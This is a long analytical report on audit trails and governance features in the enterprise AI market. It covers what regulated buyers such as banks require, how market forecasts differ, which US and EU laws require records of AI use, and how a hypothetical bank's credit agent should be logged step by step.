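# Audit trails and governance features in the market for enterprise AI: what regulated organisations require, what they pay, and how it affects competition between vendors

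## What regulated organisations buy when they buy AI governance

AI governance, as companies sell it, is the set of records, controls and outside checks that lets an organisation show what its AI systems did, who used them and where the data went. The typical buyer is a regulated enterprise, such as a bank, hospital, insurer or drug maker. Regulators supervise these organisations' use of data or automated decisions under sector law. Law firms and public bodies answer to different authorities but buy much the same things.

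A bank that adopts a chatbot has to assume that someone with legal powers will eventually ask about it, and in the United States this has become routine. By June 2026 regulators had begun to raise AI in ordinary bank examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. In September the state regulators' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) notes that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described a further increase in scrutiny.

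### Features, platforms and outside assurance

The products come in three layers, and sales material tends to blur them.

The governance features closest to the AI itself are those built into the vendor's own product. The main one is the audit trail, a time-ordered record of who or what did what, complete and protected enough for someone else to reconstruct events. When an employee uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot, Microsoft logs who started the interaction, when and where, which files or emails Copilot opened, and which plug-ins or agents took part. It keeps the entries for 180 days by default. OpenAI offers business and education customers an append-only log but keeps it for only 30 days, and OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* tells customers who need records for longer to download them continuously. Anthropic's equivalent exports activity events, chats and files. On its Enterprise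 plan, only one person in the organisation, the "Primary Owner", can switch it on, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. A firm can therefore pay for the feature and still have no usable record if nobody turns on the export or stores the exported data.

An audit trail overlaps with provenance, the record of where a particular output came from: the model version, the data retrieved, the tools called and the people who approved it. The assistant's log usually contains only part of this record, since the approval, for example, may be stored in a different system.

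The other in-product features concern custody of data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a vendor's commitment not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. Data residency is a commitment to store data, and sometimes also to process it, within a named country or region. With customer-managed keys, the vendor holds the encrypted data, but the customer controls the encryption keys and can withdraw them. Large banks care a good deal about this. *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, published by Help Net Security, quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of security at Wells Fargo, praising a recent Anthropic arrangement because "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys".

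But a large firm runs AI systems from many vendors, and a log from one system doesn't cover the others. Governance platforms fill this gap with software that inventories an organisation's AI systems, applies policies to them and collects evidence of compliance. *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, on the research firm Gartner's review site Peer Insights, requires a product to have an inventory of AI uses, an audit trail of its own, approval workflows, evidence collection, a map of which data each system uses, a catalogue of risks and regulations, connections to other software, and the ability to enforce policy while the AI is running. The site lists 54 products. Some come from large technology companies (Microsoft, IBM, ServiceNow), some from privacy and compliance specialists such as OneTrust, and some from small firms that do little else, such as Trustible and Holistic AI. The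 category is still young, and Microsoft's Purview, at the top of the list, has only eleven ratings.

Platforms and in-product features depend on each other, since a platform can only collect the data that the AI vendor makes available. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Expands Claude Compliance API With 28 Enterprise Security Integrations* (2026) reported that Anthropic connected its export to 28 outside security and compliance tools in May 2026. Some companies also sell at more than one layer. Microsoft sells both an AI assistant and the software that records what the assistant did, and it sells the same software to firms that want to monitor their staff's use of ChatGPT.

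The third layer is outside assurance. Assurance is evidence that lets a buyer, auditor or regulator rely on a claim about an AI system or its vendor. A log can also serve as assurance, but in this layer a third party vouches for the evidence. An accounting firm examines a vendor's security controls and writes a report, usually a SOC 2 report in the United States. A certification body checks that a company's AI management system meets the international standard ISO 42001. Specialist firms test the models themselves. The *AI Governance Vendor Report* from IAPP, the professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists such technical assessments as one of its four categories.

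Insurers belong here as well, because an insurer that covers AI losses has put money behind its opinion of the risk. Few do so clearly yet. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025 while standard policies left significant gaps. (The percentage flatters the trend. Hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, so the count started from very little.)

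### Who inside the firm does the buying

Different departments buy different parts of AI governance. The security team, under a chief information security officer, wants keys and logs, which it feeds into software that watches for attacks or stops sensitive data from leaving. Lawyers review the contract and want to be able to find and preserve conversations for a lawsuit. An AI manager at Google told the software-review company G2 that legal and compliance review covers ownership of intellectual property, liability, audit rights and contractual risk. Compliance and risk staff are the natural customers for a governance platform because they have to produce the evidence. Procurement asks for the certificates, often before anyone has seen the product work.

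In practice these people meet in a committee. Half of organisations have set up an AI governance committee, according to IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026). One buyer told G2 about a forum where the responsible-AI group, legal, procurement, compliance and IT must all sign off on a new tool. G2 found that approvals and demands for proof stall adoption for over a third of organisations.

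One department can also choose a platform that doesn't meet another's needs. Airia's *The three conversations that happen before an AI governance platform gets bought* describes security teams that choose a platform for visibility and overlook what a regulator would accept as evidence, and compliance teams that choose one for its documentation and then find that engineers work around it. Airia sells such a platform and has an interest in involving every department in the purchase, but the problem it describes is plausible.

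### An example: a bank with 5,000 staff

A hypothetical bank has 5,000 employees and lends mostly to borrowers in the United States, with some in the European Union. All its staff can use a general AI assistant to draft and summarise text and to search internal files. The lending department also uses an AI agent, a system that works through a task in several steps and calls other software. The agent gathers an applicant's documents, pulls the credit file, runs the bank's scoring model and writes a recommendation, which a loan officer accepts or rejects. The bank got the assistant from a large AI vendor and built the agent itself on the same vendor's model.

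The EU AI Act separates the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The vendor is the provider of the assistant and the bank is its deployer, but the bank may well be both for the agent. The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for certain listed sensitive purposes, including credit scoring and hiring, and high-risk systems carry duties that include logging. The agent is probably high-risk, while the assistant ordinarily would not be, because it is used for drafting.

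An American examiner would rank the two systems the same way by a different route. Late in 2026 the OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for what it now calls "Super Intelligence", a term it takes from an October executive order and uses for AI in general. The framework bases risk on the consequences of failure, the authority a system has and the degree of human oversight, and puts less weight on technical sophistication. A crude agent that can start payments may deserve more attention than a brilliant model that only helps with internal drafts. Its sixteen components are considerations for examiners, with no new requirements for banks, but they give a good idea of what *the examiner* would ask this bank to show:

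- a written statement of what each system may do, with its risk tier and the name of whoever is accountable for it
- the point at which the loan officer can stop or overrule the agent
- test results from before launch, and monitoring since
- what the bank knows about its AI vendor, and what its internal auditors found
- for a sample of loans, enough of a trail to reconstruct how the agent reached its recommendation

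The bank could not simply reuse its older paperwork, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other federal agencies in April, excludes generative and agentic AI. It would cover the scoring model but not the agent that runs it.

*The customers* would ask for less, in plainer words. An applicant refused a loan wants to know the reasons, what data was used, how to correct mistakes, and whether a person actually reviewed the decision. Customers who never apply for a loan may still want to know whether an employee pasted their details into the AI assistant, and whether the vendor kept those details or trained on them.

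The security team would first ask about the vendor. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* lists useful questions: whether the vendor retains prompts, responses, logs, metadata or safety signals, whether any human can read customer content, where the monitoring data is stored, who controls the keys, and which jurisdictions have authority over the servers. The team would also ask which systems the agent can access, whose credentials it uses, and how to stop it. Microsoft advises customers to audit an agent as they would a user, including what it does with its tools.

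These requests conflict because the examiner wants a long and complete record, while a privacy-minded customer would prefer no record, at least at the vendor. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's compliance export does not capture sessions on users' own machines when zero retention is in effect. A bank that chooses zero retention for such work therefore has to create and protect its own record, or do without one.

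### How large the market is

The best-known estimate, from Gartner's February report *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), puts spending on AI governance at $492 million in 2026 and over $1 billion by 2030. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that a wider market for "securing AI" would reach $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. This market also includes software that protects AI applications, controls how staff use AI, and routes traffic to models.

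The August table's line for governance platforms shows $275 million for 2026, little more than half of February's figure, and $462 million for 2027. Neither press release explains the gap. Gartner may have moved some products into the neighbouring segments, because enforcing policy while the AI runs could count as governance or as usage control. Nearly half of the $4.8 billion is in a line called "Other".

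Forrester, a rival research firm, forecasts a much larger market. Its *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* puts spending on off-the-shelf governance software at $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. At 30% annual growth, that implies roughly $5.5 billion for 2026, eleven times Gartner's February figure. Between and around these estimates are forecasts from smaller firms, including AI Markets Group's *AIMG Sizes AI Governance Platforms Market at $12.5 Billion by 2030* (2026), Global Info Research's *Global AI Governance Tools and Solutions Market 2026* (2026), MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025) and IMARC Group's *Global AI Governance Market Expected to Reach USD 5,748.6 Million by 2034*.

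| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance platforms | $492m in 2026, over $1bn by 2030 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | Governance platforms, as one segment of securing AI | $275m in 2026, $462m in 2027 |
| Gartner, August 2026 | All of securing AI | $2.8bn in 2026, $4.8bn in 2027 |
| Forrester | Off-the-shelf AI governance software, broadly drawn | $15.8bn in 2030 |
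| AI Markets Group | AI governance platforms | $12.5bn by 2030 |
| Global Info Research | Software, platforms and services | $7.0bn in 2025 |
| MarketsandMarkets | Platforms plus model-operations and privacy tools | $0.9bn in 2024 |
| IMARC Group | AI governance | $353m in 2025 |

Most of the spread probably comes from how each firm defines the market. Forrester expects tools for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge into one "unified cockpit", and appears to count them together. Global Info Research includes services, and therefore consultants' fees. The market has no natural boundary. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a field guide for technology chiefs, names 46 vendor families and offers, including Salesforce, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. The market is enormous if it includes a slice of those companies' revenue, but well under 1% of the $64 billion that Gartner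 (2026) expects the world to spend on AI models and platforms this year if it includes only firms that sell an AI inventory with approval workflows.

The platform forecasts also miss most of what the example bank would buy. Logs and retention settings usually come with an enterprise subscription, so spending on them appears as ordinary AI revenue. Wells Fargo's security chief says the arrangement he praised is exactly what the bank asked for, but it does not change Anthropic's API prices and so adds nothing to any forecaster's total.

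Gartner names "technology providers" among its clients and advertises market-share data to them, and Forrester also sells research to technology companies. Vendors use such research to promote themselves. Holistic AI quotes the $492 million figure in its marketing, and IBM gives Gartner's first ranking of governance platforms, in which IBM did well, to anyone who asks. Having vendors as customers should push forecasters' estimates upward. Gartner's estimates are among the lowest, which is mildly reassuring about Gartner but not about the other forecasters.

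### Four views of what the money buys

Even if we knew exactly how much regulated enterprises spend on AI governance, we would not know why they spend it or whether the spending changes which AI vendors win. There are four main views on these questions.

- **A premium good.** Buyers pay more for better control and better evidence, as they do for a more capable model, so a vendor that improves them can charge an assurance premium, the extra price of a product with given logging, privacy, security or certification features over the same product without them.
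- **A hurdle requirement.** A regulated buyer may not purchase at all without certain features, which is roughly what Gartner means by a shift from "nice-to-have" to "critical necessity", but it pays nothing extra to a vendor that exceeds the minimum.
- **An advantage for large vendors.** Certificates, audits and regional data centres cost much the same whether a vendor has ten customers or ten thousand, so demand for them favours companies that are already big.
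- **Paperwork.** Firms buy documents that will satisfy an examiner, and the AI systems and the people who use them carry on as before.

More than one of these can apply at once. The example bank might treat an audit log as a minimum requirement when it buys the assistant, but gladly pay extra for a better one for the credit agent, where a single bad decision can end in court.

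## The laws that require records of AI use

Few laws explicitly require organisations to keep records of their AI use. Most of the duties on banks and hospitals to keep such records come from rules written for stockbrokers' letters, drug batches and paper loan files. These rules cover AI because they apply to whatever tool a firm uses for that work.

Laws lead firms to keep records of AI use in three ways. Some rules require a log outright. Others require a result that a firm can prove only from its records, such as an accurate reason for refusing a loan. Liability law mostly lets the firm choose which records to keep, but gaps count against it if it ends up in court. The table covers the main rules of the first two kinds.

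| Rule | Who it binds | What they must record | How long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (from December 2027 for credit and hiring) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs of events | At least six months | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | The same logs, where they control them | At least six months | Same |
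| Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities brokers and dealers | Business communications, trades, accounts | Mostly three or six years | Fines and censure |
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems with electronic patient data | No period for logs; six years for required documentation | Up to roughly $2m a year for repeat violations of one provision |
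| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines and devices) | Firms that keep FDA-required records electronically | Every entry, change and deletion, with the time | As long as the underlying record | Warning letters, court action |
| Regulation B (US credit) | Lenders | The application, the information behind the decision, the notice to the applicant | 25 months for consumer credit | Damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages per person |
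| GDPR (EU personal data) | Almost anyone who handles personal data | Proof of compliance | No longer than the purpose needs | Up to €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| DORA (EU financial firms' technology) | Banks, insurers, investment firms | Supplier contracts, incidents, system logs | The firm sets the period for logs | Varies by country |

### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 is the EU's most direct rule on AI logs. A high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify situations in which the system could become dangerous or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the deployer monitor it in daily use.

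Only remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition across a crowd, have a set list of fields they must record: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A provider of credit software must decide for itself which events are relevant, and a regulator may later disagree.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the events engineers normally log (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions, errors) don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. The paper attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was meant to check what, which an ordinary log doesn't capture. Article 12 doesn't clearly require records of this, but it does require logs that help the deployer monitor the system. When a loan officer approves an agent's recommendations,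 the officer's own conduct is a large part of what needs monitoring.

Article 12 covers what a system can record, while Articles 19 and 26 cover who keeps the logs. Under Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, providers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only to logs under the party's own control, so which party must keep them depends on where the software runs and what the contract says about the data. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

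Six months is a low minimum, but some default retention periods are still shorter. Microsoft's 180 days is one to four days short of six calendar months, and OpenAI's 30 days is about five months short. The shortfall would matter for a hiring tool whose deployer had left its logs on the default setting, but not for an assistant that drafts emails.

Financial institutions already subject to EU financial-services rules on their internal arrangements must keep AI logs as part of the documentation they maintain under those rules (Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act). Under Article 26, an institution that follows its existing governance rules also meets the deployer's general duty to monitor the system. In practice, a bank probably stores the log in the loan file and keeps it for as long as it keeps the file. A bank therefore doesn't need a separate AI archive to satisfy the Act, which is a problem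 for vendors that sell one.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and hiring tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

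The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which together would have made compliance more expensive than they thought justified. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, so the duty to log is the same, and the delay gives firms no reason to expect a lighter requirement later.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the new dates. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt the whole type and model. A vendor that puts a single copy of a credit tool into use in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies without adding the logs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

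I don't expect AI agents to benefit for long from what looks like a large loophole. Their builders replace the underlying model every few months, and one of those replacements will eventually count as a significant change, though it is unclear which.

 

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same regulation lets the AI Office, the EU's central supervisor, order certain companies to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance, and fine those that refuse. The power applies to companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. The Office now has exclusive supervision of those systems, which would include many of the assistants that large AI vendors sell to banks. An order to retain data would presumably override a vendor's promise of zero data retention.

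### Standards for logging

Article 12 is brief, so much depends on the technical standards meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management, arrived in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

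The standards for logging are further behind. In May, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging. Its cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. The framework relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also unfinished in June, though it had reached its final draft. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international text supplies the technical specification and the European text connects it to the Act.

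The draft gives a fair idea of what providers will face. It has rules for choosing which events to log, continually reconsidering that choice, and storing and protecting the logs. It groups events under the three purposes in Article 12. The German engineering association VDE notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as new users or a new environment. Most of this is a method for deciding what to log, so buyers probably won't get a universal list of fields from it.

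Few outsiders can see how these choices are made. In late November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the logging standard is final, a vendor that advertises "Article 12 compliance" is relying on its own interpretation of the article's three paragraphs.

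### Records in American finance

Securities firms face the strictest record-keeping rules in American finance. SEC Rule 17a-4 makes brokers and dealers keep communications about their business for three years, and some core financial records for six. For decades they had to store electronic records on media that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to use an ordinary system instead, if it keeps a complete audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and it must let the firm recreate the original version of an altered record.

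The rule doesn't mention AI, but it plainly covers an email to a client that an AI assistant drafted and a broker sent. It's less clear whether a question that an employee types into a chatbot counts as a communication under the rule. Firms have reason to be cautious. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms more than $1.1 billion in total, largely because staff had discussed business on personal phones that the firms didn't record. Staff who do client work in a personal chatbot account create much the same gap in a firm's records.

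FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, has said since 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its oversight report for 2026, it suggested that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also warned that an AI agent's long chains of steps can make an outcome hard to trace, and told firms to think about how they would track an agent's actions and decisions. These are suggestions for meeting existing supervision duties, so a firm could in principle satisfy FINRA another way, though it's hard to see how it could supervise an agent without a record of what the agent did.

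For lenders, the more important duty is to explain a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, and the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published guidance in 2023 on how this applied to AI, then withdrew it in May 2025. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, point out that neither the withdrawal nor the 2026 amendments to Regulation B changed the requirement.

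Regulation B does not require an AI log, but a lender that can't reconstruct which factors decided a case can't know whether its letter to the applicant was true. Guda and colleagues met this problem when they built agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents' tool calls were logged, but nobody could match the logs to the cases. Internal auditors found more problems of this kind than the security testers did. The account comes from consultants describing their own project, so the successes it reports call for more caution than the failures.

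Banks also have supervisory guidance on models. For fifteen years the main text was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, and much of the model paperwork in American banks goes back to it. The April 2026 guidance that replaced it, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative and agentic AI. Even for the models it does cover, it states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", and it describes an inventory of models only as common practice and documentation only as helpful.

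Although the guidance excludes agents, it tells banks to apply their general risk management to tools outside its scope, and examiners can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads it the same way. The agencies also promised to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI, a request that CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described as planned in July. For now, banks have little guidance on agents beyond the questions examiners ask.

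### Health records and medicines

HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals, health insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data. An AI vendor that handles such data for a hospital is normally one of those contractors, so the rule applies to it directly. The rule does not specify which events to record.

HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to the organisation's security policies and procedures, and to written records of any action or assessment that the rule requires it to document. That probably includes a report showing that someone reviewed the logs in March, but it doesn't obviously include the raw log of every file an assistant opened. Sales material often says that HIPAA requires six years of logs. Keeping raw logs that long is a cautious choice, and a costly one for a hospital with a busy AI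 system, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

The rules for medicines are more exact. Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations applies when a company keeps an electronic record that another FDA rule requires, such as the manufacturing record of a batch of tablets. The company must keep a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes may not hide earlier entries, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. The FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail provisions, but the rules that require the records themselves remain binding.

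Part 11 was written in the 1990s, and the "operators" whose actions it refers to were surely meant to be people. If an AI agent fills in a batch record overnight, the company has to decide whose action that was. The sensible answer is to record both the agent and the employee responsible for it, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require this.

### Two European laws already in force

The GDPR gives organisations reasons both to keep records of AI use and to delete them. Its accountability principle requires an organisation to show that it handles personal data lawfully, which favours keeping records. But its storage-limitation principle forbids keeping data that identifies people once the purpose no longer requires it. Prompt logs often contain a lot of such data because staff paste in customers' letters and account details.

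Most of the other rules set a minimum retention period, while storage limitation sets a maximum without giving a number. A firm has to choose a period and be able to defend it. A specific legal duty to keep a record is generally a good defence, but keeping everything in case a regulator asks would be a poor one. This gives European buyers a reason to pay for control over deletion as well as longer storage.

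The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. It affects AI through its rules on technology suppliers. A bank must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and those contracts must state where the supplier stores and processes data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the supplier. An AI vendor that refuses these rights can't easily sell to European banks for such functions. More detailed rules under DORA require banks to have logging procedures but let them decide which events to log and how long to keep the logs.

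### When there is no rule but there may be a lawsuit

Legally required retention periods often end well before the risk of a lawsuit does. Regulation B lets a lender discard a consumer's application file after 25 months, but an applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank that deletes files on schedule could face a discrimination claim in the fourth year with no record of how its AI agent treated the applicant.

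Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, American firms must also stop deleting relevant material. If a firm loses electronic evidence it should have preserved, a federal judge can order steps to repair the harm to the other side. If the firm destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume it was unfavourable to the firm. Lawyers therefore want to be able to preserve one employee's AI conversations without keeping everyone's.

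The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, in products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. The directive deals with injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it matters to the maker of a diagnostic system but hardly at all to a bank that wrongly refuses a loan.

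Records can also hurt the organisation that keeps them. A log showing that a loan officer accepted 400 recommendations in a row, spending four seconds on each, would greatly help a plaintiff. Some lawyers will therefore prefer short retention periods, and they are free to recommend them where no rule sets a minimum.

### What the example bank must keep for its credit agent

Suppose the agent recommends rejecting an application from a borrower in Ohio, and the loan officer agrees. Regulation B normally gives the bank 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The bank then keeps the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months.

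Getting the reasons right is difficult. The scoring model may have lowered the applicant's score because of high card balances, while the agent's written recommendation focused on irregular income that it found in the bank statements. If the officer refused because of the income and the letter cites the card balances, the letter is wrong. To check, the bank needs the documents the agent retrieved, the score and its main factors, the text of the recommendation and the officer's decision, all tied to that application, although no American rule lists those items.

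Rule 17a-4 has no bearing on the loan, since the bank isn't acting as a securities broker. HIPAA doesn't apply either.

For a borrower in the European Union, more law applies:

- The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's top court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a loan officer at the end of the process may not take the bank outside the rule. The court added in 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.
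- The EU's revised consumer credit rules, which started to apply on 20 November 2026, let a consumer ask for human intervention and a clear explanation when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means.
- DORA applies if the bank has an authorised business in the EU, and the agent's place in lending may well make the AI vendor a supplier to an important function.
- The AI Act's logging duties follow in December 2027, unless the agent is already in use by then and its design stays the same.

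The bank would probably count as the agent's provider, so it would have to design the logs as well as keep them. It can't do that alone, because the company that supplies the model holds part of the evidence. The amended Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs, and breaches now carry fines.

If the bank repurposes the general assistant to assess borrowers, the bank can become the provider of a high-risk system even though it built nothing. The original vendor would ordinarily have to cooperate and hand over documentation, but the amended Act exempts a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. Buyers therefore have reason to check the terms of use for that restriction.

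The bank must legally keep the American loan file for at least 25 months, and it has a practical reason to keep it for five years or more. For Europeans, it must justify whatever period it picks. Vendors keep logs for far less than 25 months by default, so the bank has to keep its own copy.

### Whether the law drives the demand

Europe's sixteen-month delay ought to show whether firms buy governance products because the AI Act forces them to. If they do, some should have cut or deferred the spending. Otherwise, little should have changed.

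Good evidence on this is scarce. Law firms told clients to carry on. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, which is typical, warns that the extra time "should not slow organizations' compliance efforts". But law firms sell compliance work, and their advice doesn't show what clients did with their budgets, most of which they had probably set before the regulation passed in July.

Gartner's forecasts are only weak evidence of the delay's effect on the market. Its August forecast for governance platforms in 2026, published a month after the delay became law, was far below its February one. The delay may not explain the drop, because the two forecasts may not measure the same market and the postponement had been under discussion since the previous November. In August, Gartner also forecast that the segment would grow by 68% in 2027, although the EU's high-risk duties will apply only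 in the last month of that year. Gartner evidently doesn't expect buyers to wait for the deadline, but its forecast doesn't show what they will actually buy.

American banks are better evidence that demand doesn't depend on the AI Act. Wells Fargo wanted logs encrypted with its own keys, although no federal statute specifically requires a bank to log its AI assistant and the 2026 model guidance exempts the technology. The bank still faces examiners' questions and possible lawsuits from applicants, and it has customers' data to protect. The legal duties behind these pressures long predate generative AI, and postponing the AI Act would not suspend them.

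This also makes banks a poor group for testing the effect of the delay. The AI Act would have added little to the records they already had to keep, so postponing it changed little for them. Employers outside finance that use AI to screen job applicants in Europe would be a better test. Many of them have no sector regulator and no tradition of keeping decision records, so the Act's logging duties would be largely new to them. If those firms kept buying audit trails through late 2026 and 2027, it would be much harder to argue that they were buying only because of the deadline.

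## How an AI audit trail is built and where it fails

If the refused borrower in Ohio complains, the example bank will need a single record of what its credit agent did. The loan software, the agent, the document store, the credit bureau connection and the system that prints letters each log only part of this, and the bank can combine their entries only if someone planned for it in advance.

### One refusal, step by step

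The table shows the application's progress over a morning, using invented times. The third column lists the records the bank would want, which are more than agent software usually keeps without extra work.

| Time | What happens | What the trail should contain | Where the entry starts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | A loan officer starts the agent on the application | The officer's identity, the agent's own identity, the case number | Loan software |
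| 09:14:03 | The agent loads its instructions and calls the language model | The version of the instructions, the full prompt, the model requested, the model that ran | Agent software |
| 09:14:06 | The agent retrieves bank statements and a payslip | An identifier and a digital fingerprint for each file | Document store |
| 09:14:11 | The agent pulls the credit file | The tool, the exact request, the credentials used, the result | Credit bureau connection |
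| 09:14:15 | The agent runs the scoring model | The model's version, its inputs, the score and the main factors behind it | Scoring service |
| 09:14:19 | The agent looks up the bank's lending policy | The policy's version and the date it took effect | Policy store |
| 09:14:32 | The agent recommends refusal because of irregular income | The full text, and the result of any automatic check on it | Agent software |
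| 11:42:50 | The officer accepts the recommendation | The officer's identity, what was on the screen, any edits | Loan software |
| 11:43:20 | The bank sends the letter | The reasons given and the time of sending | Letter system |

Recording which model ran is harder than it looks, because the model name in the bank's settings is often only an alias that the vendor points at a new version from time to time. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, and they designed the format mainly for coding agents, but a lender has the same problem. Both fields are optional, presumably because the software doesn't always have this information.

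Along with the words the officer typed, the prompt includes the bank's standing instructions, the retrieved text and the tool descriptions, any of which an engineer may have changed the week before. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes giving each of these a version number, logging every change with a name and a time, and recording approvals and waivers in the same trail as the technical events. It illustrates the need with a hypothetical bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which version was live, whether an emergency fix had altered the instructions, and who approved the launch, but the answers are spread across configuration files, engineering logs and old emails.

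For tool calls, the bank should record the request and the result separately. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, do this in a research prototype that stores eight things about each action:

- what the agent proposed to do
- which rules checked the proposal, and their verdicts
- who approved it, and what that person was shown
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
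- the documents and earlier results the agent was working from
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- which other agent, if any, delegated the task

The difference between a proposed action and its result could decide the Ohio case. Suppose the agent requested twelve months of bank statements, but the document store returned only three because of a size limit. A reviewer who saw only a log of requests might conclude that the agent had seen a full year of income before it called the income irregular.

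### Joining the entries into one trace

Each system has to copy shared identifiers into its own entries so that entries from different systems can be joined. Timestamps can't reliably match them, because clocks on different machines differ slightly and the agent may be working on several applications at once. A case number ties an entry to the Ohio application. A run number distinguishes the agent's first attempt from another made after the borrower sends a missing document. A parent number identifies the step that triggered the current one, so an investigator can follow the chain back from the letter to the credit file.

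Nobody could match the logs from Guda and colleagues' identity-checking agents to cases, so the team made every tool call carry the case number. Internal auditors could then rebuild the whole sequence for any applicant from that number alone. The idea was simple, but installing it was tedious because the team had to change every tool to accept the number and pass it on, and then test every tool again. They concluded that firms need to decide how tools will carry an identifier before they build them, because a logging system added afterwards can't recover an identifier that the tools never received.

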